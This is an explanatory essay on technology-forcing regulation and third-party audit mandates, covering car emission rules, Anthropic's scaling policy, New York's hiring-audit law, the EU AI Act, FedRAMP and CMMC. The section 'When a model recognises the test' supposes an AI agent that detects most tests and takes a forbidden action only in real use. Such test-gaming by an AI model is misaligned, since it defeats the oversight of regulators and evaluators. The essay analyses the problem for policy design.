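A carmaker can also meet a standard during testing but not otherwise. Ruckelshaus noted in 1973 that Ford had "traditionally" tuned its test cars differently from the cars it sold.

Volkswagen went much further, selling nearly 500,000 diesel cars in the United States from 2009 to 2015 with a "defeat device", software that detected laboratory tests. It did this partly by monitoring the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is driving on rollers. The software ran the emission controls properly during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

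Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The refusal was a credible threat because drivers could buy another company's car. Volkswagen agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion in 2016, and the European Union began requiring road tests the following year.

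### When technology forcing works

In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) compare the emission limits with a 1969 federal airbag mandate for the same industry. They argue that how a regulator carries out such a policy strongly affects whether new technology develops and spreads. The government repeatedly delayed the airbag rule and cancelled it in 1981, but the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983. Front airbags became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 models.

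The car cases also suggest that rules requiring new technology work best when a prototype exists and the remaining problems are cost, durability and scale. These are only a few examples from one industry, but an AI company's experience with its own rules fits the pattern.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. To meet the policy's third safety level, the company developed classifiers that filter a model's inputs and outputs to block help with chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). It activated that level's safeguards in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led a later revision of the policy, believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without a rule like this.

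The higher levels were more like the electric-car mandate. They would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within two years without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic. Admitting that a model had reached those levels would have triggered the requirement, and Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

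Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. It now publishes goals and grades its own progress towards them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, argues that this honesty is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Karnofsky concludes that the best targets are ambitious but achievable. A law that bound every developer could make more targets achievable, but not those that require a defence nobody knows how to build.

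### Proposals for AI

*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes that outside bodies set safety standards and that independent auditors check compliance, with the power to block a model's release. It suggests starting in California and cites the state's air regulator as a precedent. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a system in which developers would need government approval before developing a frontier model and again before deploying it.

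Either system could require only the best existing safeguards. *Require AGI to be Explainable* is closer to the 1970 law because it would require developers to explain what advanced AI systems believe. Its author admits that this depends on an automated way to find those beliefs.

Current American AI law requires much less. California and New York have transparency and safety rules for frontier developers that took effect in 2026, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). Karnofsky sees nothing close to a law requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, and thinks it is much easier to require what developers already do. California's 1960s emission rules also applied only once working devices existed.

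Some critics would avoid mandates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) opposes new statutes aimed at specific technological threats and argues that "the law must not chase" technology, however fast it moves. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends tax credits and procurement incentives, which it expects to face less political resistance. Lawfare points to the American car insurers' institute, whose crash tests led carmakers to adopt safety features that later became federal requirements. But crash tests inform people who are buying protection for themselves, whereas smog and many of the worst AI risks mostly harm other people.

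An AI regulator would have some advantages over the EPA of 1973. Blocking a new AI model is a more credible threat than shutting down the car industry, because the developer can keep selling its older models. A developer can also disprove its rivals' claims that a rule can't be met, as Honda did. After Anthropic deployed its classifiers, it was harder for rivals to call such filters impractical, and some have built similar ones.

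Independent suppliers would be harder to find, because developers build many safeguards themselves and large technology companies now own several of the testing vendors. A supplier would also need to know that developers would have to buy its product or an equivalent. Otherwise, it could end up like the Californian device makers of 1964.

### What an AI standard could measure

A regulator could require that no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeed, since "safe" is too vague for a legal limit. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. For a limit of 1 in a million, they would need about 3 million.

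Even then, the number would mean less than grams per mile. Each gram of pollution a car avoids helps a little, and the reductions add up across millions of cars, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of working, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and can then share the method. The number of hours that skilled attackers need to find a reliable jailbreak might be a better target, though that number would depend on who the attackers were.

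Measuring how dangerous a model is without safeguards is harder still. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A law that applied only to models proven to have dangerous abilities might therefore apply too late. Testing whether a model meets a limit on how often its safeguards fail is easier.

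### Whether AI tests are good enough for a law

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI tests can't support the kind of regulation that works for cars. Physics explains why a car that withstands a crash at 50 kilometres per hour should also withstand a slower one, but no comparable theory connects a language model's answers on a test to its answers elsewhere.

Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. Suppose every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help" and no safe request does. The toy could get a perfect score by refusing anything with that word, but still explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without using it. Stanovsky and colleagues want people to approve high-risk decisions and users of lower-risk systems to get clear warnings.

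The argument is strong against treating a test score as a guarantee, but weaker against using tests to estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. If testers draw requests at random from real conversations, they can estimate the failure rate without knowing why failures happen, just as a pollster can predict an election without a theory of voting. The estimate becomes unreliable when people start using the system differently, and attackers will look for requests that the sample missed.

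Carmakers can design for the test even when the test is a physical crash. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US crashed seven small SUVs that had good ratings for protecting drivers in one type of frontal collision. Only one protected the front passenger equally well. The institute then started rating the passenger side too. AI regulators would likewise have to keep changing their tests.

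### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, for instance because test questions look artificial. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Suppose a law lets an AI agent take a forbidden action in at most 1 percent of tasks. The agent takes it in 5 percent of real tasks, but it recognises nine out of ten tests and never takes the action in those. Its measured rate is therefore 0.5 percent, and it passes even though its real rate is five times the limit. More tests of the same kind would make the regulator more confident in the 0.5 percent figure without bringing it closer to the real rate.

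A ban on deliberate cheating wouldn't cover this agent if its developer hadn't intended the behaviour. The law would have to hold the developer responsible for the gap between test results and real use, whatever the cause. Regulators would also need an equivalent of the road test in the Volkswagen case, such as access to records of what the agent did for real customers. Those records can contain private data, which even METR's embedded team at Anthropic can't see.

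Developers could also release a model to a small share of customers first, much as the EPA introduced catalysts in California first, and measure failures there. This would quickly reveal the failures of the agent in the example, but it would do little to reveal rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million tasks has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a trial of a million tasks.

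## Audit mandates in New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor measure how the results differ by race and sex, and to publish a summary. It sets no limit on those differences, so an employer can keep using a tool even if the audit finds large ones. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the law was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial AI systems.

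The European Union's AI Act covers far more uses of AI, but it lets many companies assess their own products.

### What New York's law requires

New York City makes employers and employment agencies responsible for getting their hiring tools audited. Most of them rent these tools from software vendors, but the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. So employers, agencies and their auditors usually can't see a tool's inner workings or training data.

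The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out how auditors calculate impact ratios. The auditor first works out the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool advances, for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. If the tool scores applicants instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

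American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, and the calculation it requires leaves out age and disability.

Employers need a new audit every year and must tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day.

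### How employers decide that the law doesn't cover them

New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Suppose two companies score applicants with the same software. One gives the score half the weight in its decision, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30 percent and an interview 40 percent, so it doesn't. Each company decides for itself whether the rules apply, and applicants can't see the weights.

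Employers have good reason to want the law not to apply to them. No regulator has promised to protect those that publish an audit, so a bad result could help someone sue for discrimination. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and publishing it adds $30,000 in expected legal costs. Even if the city always imposed the maximum fine of $547,500, an employer that cared only about money would comply only if it thought the chance of being caught was at least 9 percent.

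An employer can also stop using the tool, as some have done according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether applicants benefit depends on what replaces the software, and no law makes employers publish the selection rates of their human recruiters.

### What 391 employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 percent).

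The 95 percent of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may have no such tool, or may have decided that theirs isn't covered. Others may be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

The published results are hard to interpret. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the student search produced 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, 96 percent of them above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse numbers may have kept them private.

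Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a broader search, partly because the city keeps no public register of audits. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. Of the 116 audits, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier 96 percent, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios.

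### What the audits were worth

An audit may contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it, because the rules let auditors pool data from several users of the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports probably included results from the same analyses. Pooling makes audits cheaper, but the same tool can affect groups differently at companies that set different pass marks.

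Auditors can use test data when there is too little real data, and 16 percent of the reports did. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 however biased the real tool is.

Missing information is more common. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose another 20 people apply in the example with 100 men and 100 women, but don't give their sex. If all 20 are women and the tool rejects them, the women's impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If it advances them all, the ratio rises to 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they have the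 same mix of race and sex as the others, that share drops to 28 percent.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked this information for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

The rules allowed most of these weaknesses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They also don't specify whether the audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring decision.

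The law created only a little business for auditors. Eleven firms produced the 44 reports, an average of four each in 16 months. Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI produced more than half. Audits are supposed to be annual, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tools or moved the reports to another page.

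Software can do most of the required arithmetic. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that their company, Eticas.ai, built for employers covered by Local Law 144. The company adapted its broader method for auditing bias to the law's requirements. A cheap, accurate calculation is useful, but an auditor who also investigates why a tool favours one group has to charge more for work that the law doesn't require.

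### How New York enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the state's auditors called the city hotline to make some, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

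The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, concerning, for example, auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 companies were on researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The city was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, which gave others another reason not to publish audits.

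The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make if they don't know that software rejected them.

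The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The department's pursuit of large payments in other areas may persuade more employers to buy an audit. But extra staff won't help when an employer uses a tool in a way the rules don't cover.

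Discrimination law could do more to create demand for good audits. Employers that only have to publish a number want it to look good, but liability for discrimination gives them a reason to find problems before a court does. In December 2025 New York State expressly allowed claims against employers whose practices have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Illinois has banned AI with discriminatory effects in employment decisions since January 2026. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) covers these state developments and the enforcement gaps in New York City.

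### Who assesses high-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. Unlike a New York employer, the provider usually knows how its system works. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

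Some assessments involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for the job. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, work for Germany's accreditation body and have mapped who assesses what:

| Kind of AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise a notified body |
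| Hiring, education and the other listed high-risk uses | The provider |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or toy | Depends on the law for that product; often a notified body |
| Part of a vehicle | No assessment under the AI Act at present |

In a self-assessment under the EU AI Act, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces these steps. A company that sells CV-screening software in Europe will face broader requirements than a New York employer but won't need an outside auditor. It may buy testing software, legal advice and help with paperwork, so the Act probably increases demand for compliance tools more than for third-party evaluations.

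A provider can also decide that a system in a listed category isn't high-risk. This exemption covers systems with a limited role, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment without materially influencing the decision. It resembles the discretion New York gives employers, but the provider has to document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask. Inspectors can therefore find companies that have exempted themselves, if those companies register.

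Jacobs and colleagues also criticise how the Act treats regulated products. The Act counts an AI system in a toy or medical device as high-risk only if the law for that product already requires a third-party assessment. Those laws mostly classify products by their traditional dangers, so they can miss risks from the AI.

### Why the EU postponed its rules

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. They will now apply to the listed uses, such as hiring, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The regulation cites delays in official standards and in setting up national authorities. It also moved AI in machinery to the same category as vehicles, with requirements to follow under machinery law.

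Many systems will have even longer to comply, because a provider that has sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and put off major redesigns. The exemption is probably worth more to a maker of medical devices than to a software company that rebuilds its product every few months.

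The supply of outside assessors, called notified bodies, is also behind schedule. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that approve these bodies and supervise the market. By June 17, 2026, only 9 of the 27 had named both, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that approvals for AI might not begin until early 2027. In 2025 it warned that a shortage could "massively hinder" the Act, according to *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025).

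To fill the gap, the 2026 regulation lets some notified bodies approved under existing product laws assess AI systems for 18 months. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the deadline for AI in products, so bodies that want to continue will need a new approval by then.

Official standards should make compliance easier, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* cites the wait for them as one reason for the delay. The standards could also reduce demand for outside assessors, because once those for biometric systems are available, providers that fully apply them can choose to assess themselves.

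### Whether the EU rules changed spending

There is little direct evidence of how much companies have spent because of the Act. The 2026 regulation describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected", which suggests that some companies had already started preparing, but it gives no spending figure.

Gartner's August forecast for 2026 spending on AI governance platforms was much lower than its February one. Between the two, on May 7, EU negotiators agreed on the delay, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The timing is consistent with customers postponing purchases, but the forecasts cover the whole world, and Gartner may also have changed what it counts.

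A better test would compare vendors' sales to European companies whose deadlines moved against sales to similar companies that the Act doesn't affect. If the delay mattered, sales to the European companies should have slowed after May. Even a temporary slowdown could do lasting damage to a startup that hired staff for the 2026 deadline and can't afford to wait another 16 months.

### Outside evaluation of the most capable models

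The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with additional duties for those that pose systemic risk, mainly the most capable ones. The start date for enforcing these rules remained August 2, 2026.

To comply, developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and often expects developers to use at least the state of the art in assessing and reducing risks. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, but developers that sign it commit to having outsiders evaluate their models.

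The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises that duty. Qualified independent evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk, and the developer must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its reasoning text and a version with as few safeguards as possible. A test of the ordinary version might show only that a filter blocked dangerous answers, not what the model could do if someone got past it.

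A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators only if the model is already proven to be about as safe as another one, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The similarity exemption could remove a lot of paid work if developers release new versions often. Exempting a minor update makes sense, but small changes can add up. If each of five versions is 10 percent better than the last at a dangerous task, each looks similar to its predecessor, but the fifth is 46 percent better than the first.

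The exemption for when no evaluator is available could keep the market small. If there are few evaluators, developers can more easily say that none is available, which leaves less income to attract new ones. Without the exemption, a developer might have to delay a release because two or three organisations were busy, and those organisations could charge very high prices. Requiring developers to publish their attempts to hire an evaluator, including the terms they offered, would make a weak effort easier to spot.

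The code also has limited legal force. Developers can rely on it to show compliance once the authorities have judged it adequate, but according to the 2026 regulation, following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. The code also doesn't remove the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its own evaluator. The EU has another source of evidence because it also buys evaluations through public tenders.

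### How a mandate affects what companies buy

If a law requires a test, companies have a reason to buy the cheapest one that complies. Companies that would have paid for a better test anyway may still do so, but the law gives the others no reason to.

The cheapest way to meet or avoid the requirements differs between these rules. A New York employer can avoid an audit by giving its tool slightly less weight in its decisions, or it can publish an audit based on other companies' data. A European provider of hiring software can assess itself. A developer that has signed the EU's code may be able to argue that its new model is similar to an old one.

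The number of useful audits depends on how many companies the law covers, how many of those comply, and how good the audits are. Suppose 1,000 employers use hiring software, 20 percent of them decide the law covers them, half of those get an audit, and a quarter of the audits are good enough to reveal bias. That makes 25 useful audits. Perfect enforcement would raise the number only to 50, because the law would still not cover the other 800 employers. Covering all 1,000 employers without improving enforcement or quality would produce 125. Perfect enforcement and good audits would produce 200.

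Defenders of Local Law 144 can reply that a weak first mandate builds capacity that stricter laws can use later. *Null Compliance* criticises the law but credits it with creating a market for auditors and a place to experiment with auditing methods. The law also gave outsiders much more to criticise than they had before. Many of the published reports are poor, but they gave Gerchick and colleagues enough material to make ten detailed recommendations for future laws.

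The European case lends some support to this argument. The EU can ask notified bodies to assess AI in medical devices because these organisations, created under earlier product laws, already know how to inspect such devices. They need new skills to inspect AI systems, but they don't have to start from nothing.

New York's experience is less encouraging, because the audits its law requires consist mainly of calculating ratios. Eticas.ai had a broader auditing method before it built its program for Local Law 144, so in that case the law created demand for a narrower service than the company could provide. Auditors who do only this work won't learn much about other kinds of testing, such as testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Companies whose business depends on an easy requirement may also oppose a harder one.

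A weak law is more likely to lead to a better one if it produces usable records. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a central public register that keeps old versions available and uses a standard, machine-readable format. New York could also follow the EU in requiring employers to register any hiring software they consider exempt and document why. The city could then check those decisions, and researchers could finally estimate how many employers break the law.

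## What earlier government buying rules did to private markets

Government purchasing conditions bind only companies that sell to the government, but suppliers that adapt to meet them may then offer the same thing to other customers. Safety clauses in government AI contracts are too new to show whether this happens, but purchasing rules for buildings, cloud software and defence suppliers have a longer record.

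### Green offices in California

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a voluntary certification for buildings, run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. A developer registers a project and earns points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up polluted land. By 2008, 40 Californian cities had a green building policy. Most such policies required new public buildings to meet a standard, usually LEED.

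In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) asked whether private developers in these cities followed the government's example. They left out the state's four largest cities, which had no good match, and seven cities whose rules also covered private buildings.

Cities with green building rules tend to be larger, richer and more environmentally minded, so they would probably have had more green buildings even without the rules. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared them with cities of similar size where a similar share of vehicles were Toyota Priuses, a sign of green tastes. This gave them 26 cities with a rule and 180 without one. The two groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations, which the researchers had not used for matching.

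A separate comparison covered 80 cities that had no rule of their own but bordered a city that did. The percentages in the table compare one year's effect with the average city's total for 2001 to 2008.

| Extra per year after the rule | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Professionals who passed the LEED exam | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

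Local governments registered 0.56 more buildings a year, so the private increase was nearly four times as large. The effect also reached neighbouring cities, where officials had no rule to promote, so planning offices favouring green projects in the cities with rules probably don't explain all of it.

The evidence is weaker on some points. Matching can't remove differences that nobody measured, such as a local building industry that was already turning green and encouraged the council to act. When Simcoe and Toffel looked at how registrations changed after each city adopted its rule, the effect in the 26 cities was positive but no longer statistically significant. The effect in neighbouring cities remained significant, but professionals there had been passing the exam at a faster rate than those in the comparison cities even before the rules took effect, perhaps because councils usually debate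 such a rule in public first.

Simcoe and Toffel also counted certificates, not energy savings. In one engineering study they cite, 121 LEED buildings used 25 to 30 percent less energy than the national average, but the owners volunteered the data, and those with disappointing results may not have shared them.

### FedRAMP: one security check for many agencies

A company that sells cloud software to US federal agencies generally needs approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The program began in 2011 and is meant to let agencies reuse one another's security checks.

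On the older route, known as Rev 5, a vendor could start with a readiness report from an outside assessor. If FedRAMP accepted the report, the vendor earned a "Ready" label. The vendor then worked with an agency that wanted the service, and FedRAMP listed the service as "in process". After an assessor tested the service and the agency authorised it, FedRAMP reviewed the whole package. This could take several months or even years, according to ExecutiveGov.

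Approval can be worth the effort when other agencies reuse it. FedRAMP's online marketplace lists 14 agency authorisations for Datadog's government product, 13 of them reuses. Many other products have one authorisation or none. Suppose approval costs $500,000 and each agency brings in $100,000 of profit. A vendor would make $900,000 with 14 agencies but lose $400,000 with one. A startup has to spend the money before it knows how many agencies will use its product.

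Small vendors may not know how much they will have to spend. According to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026*, FedRAMP dropped a planned requirement to provide pricing information and will not publish assessors' prices on its marketplace. Vendors will have to collect quotes one by one.

FedRAMP approvals have sped up. By July 2025, the programme had authorised 114 services that fiscal year, more than twice as many as in all of the previous year, according to GSA (2025), the agency that runs it. FedRAMP (2025) counted 118, and the difference matches the four services it had approved through 20x, a new, faster route. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reports that the total number of authorised services later passed 500, with another 75 in progress. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, wants thousands within a few years.

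The 20x route replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks of a vendor's systems, and GSA expects approval to take weeks for most services. The second pilot received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) approved the first group on March 6 and six more providers by April 27, and found that vendors could build the automated checks into tools they already used. Only selected vendors could apply, including those that had passed the first pilot, so ordinary applicants may find the process harder.

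FedRAMP's 2026 rules then opened 20x to cloud companies generally and replaced the old impact levels with certification classes, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*. In early November, FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification in the new Class C. It is too early to say whether the reform has brought in many small vendors.

These numbers count federal approvals. They don't measure whether a hospital or a bank now gets more secure software because an agency asked for it first. Simcoe and Toffel could measure the equivalent effect for buildings.

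### Why the Pentagon wanted outside checks

Defence suppliers hold sensitive but unclassified files, known as controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as technical drawings. When a drawing is stolen from a machine shop, most of the harm falls on the military rather than the shop.

The Pentagon already required such suppliers to protect this information, but it relied largely on their own reports that they had done so. A supplier that exaggerated could win a contract without paying for the required protections, and the Pentagon might never find out.

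In November 2026, the US Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. It alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies lacked required security plans for long periods and submitted inaccurate assessments of their own security, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). Although the settlement doesn't prove the allegations, it shows that a contractor can face a large bill for misreporting its security even when the government hasn't identified a breach.

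Lawsuits like this give suppliers some reason to be honest. If a company could save $388,600 by skipping the security work and lying about it, a 3 percent chance of having to pay $13 million would be enough to make lying cost more than it saved, on average. The threat is weaker for a small machine shop that has too few assets to pay a judgment.

The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits assessors, calls self-assessment a proven failure and says nothing can replace outside verification. It has an obvious interest in outside assessments being required, though the ILC allegations fit its argument.

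The Pentagon responded by introducing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. After a review in 2021, it cut the number of levels from five to three and let more suppliers assess themselves. Level 1 covers basic safeguards, Level 2 covers 110 controls for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI), and Level 3 adds defences against advanced attackers. The Pentagon did not finish writing the regulations until 2025, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

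### The pause in CMMC

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended its requirement for outside assessments, four months before it would have started to apply to most suppliers with controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the department, announced the decision in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* gives the original schedule.

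| Planned start | What suppliers would need | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 | In force |
| November 2026 | Outside certification at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
| 2028 | The applicable level in all covered contracts | Suspended |

In September, the Pentagon ordered its contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts and tenders. Programme offices can't choose to require one, according to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026). Suppliers still have to protect the information and assess themselves, and the government will do some checks itself. The task force reviewing the programme had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October, but the suspension was still in place at a congressional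 hearing on November 18, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The Pentagon attributed the pause to high costs and a shortage of assessors. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*, it cited Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small company $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. If the two groups of companies are otherwise similar, the outside assessment accounts for about a third of the cost. Suspending it saves a company that third at most, because the company still has to meet the security requirements.

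Costs vary a lot. The chief executive of SmartCert, a company with five people, told the hearing that it got a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any repairs. The Pentagon expected Level 3 to cost a small business $2.7 million at first and $490,000 a year after that, on top of the cost of Level 2, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025).

Assessors were also in short supply. The Cyber AB had authorised only 92 assessment organisations by December 2025, while about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2, according to Smith (2026) in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. The Pentagon estimated that about 95 percent of Level 2 companies would need an outside assessor, according to Secureframe's *CMMC Phase 2 Preparation*. Certificates last three years, so if all 80,000 contractors needed one, each organisation would have to complete about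 290 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. PreVeil (2026), which sells security software to these contractors, counted about 1,600 certificates issued by June 2026, enough for 2 percent of the 80,000.

*Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the CMMC programme needed thousands of assessors, and that having more of them would also lower fees. But a firm that trains assessors needs to expect work for them, and by then the Pentagon had already revised the programme once and spent years writing its rules.

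The Pentagon could also have reduced the number of companies that need a certificate by making it clearer which files should be marked as CUI. Officials and large contractors often mark files that don't need protection, and some have marked information that was already public, as small businesses complained in Federal News Network's *CMMC review* (2026). A subcontractor that isn't sure what counts will usually protect everything. The Professional Services Council, a trade association, wants the Pentagon to fix the marking without postponing or weakening the rules. According to SmartCert's chief executive, the task force agreed that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. But even if clearer marking halved that number, each assessment organisation would have to handle about 145 companies a year.

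### How public buying can reach private customers

Once a supplier has paid to meet the government's standard, it can often offer the same product to private customers at little extra cost. Suppose a more secure version of a product costs $600,000 to develop, and ten private customers would each pay $40,000 extra for it. Those customers would bring in only $400,000, so the supplier won't develop it for them alone. If government contracts cover the other $200,000, the supplier will develop it, and the private customers benefit because taxpayers share the development cost.

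This works only if the government and other customers get the same product. Product names on the FedRAMP marketplace, such as Datadog for Government, Moodle for Government and Cellebrite Government Cloud, suggest that many vendors sell agencies a separate edition. Vendors may carry some of the security work over to the ordinary edition, but they don't have to.

Shared costs don't seem to explain the result in California either. If the rules had worked mainly by letting existing suppliers cut their prices, the effect should have been larger in small cities, where suppliers had the most to gain from extra business. Simcoe and Toffel did not find a larger effect there.

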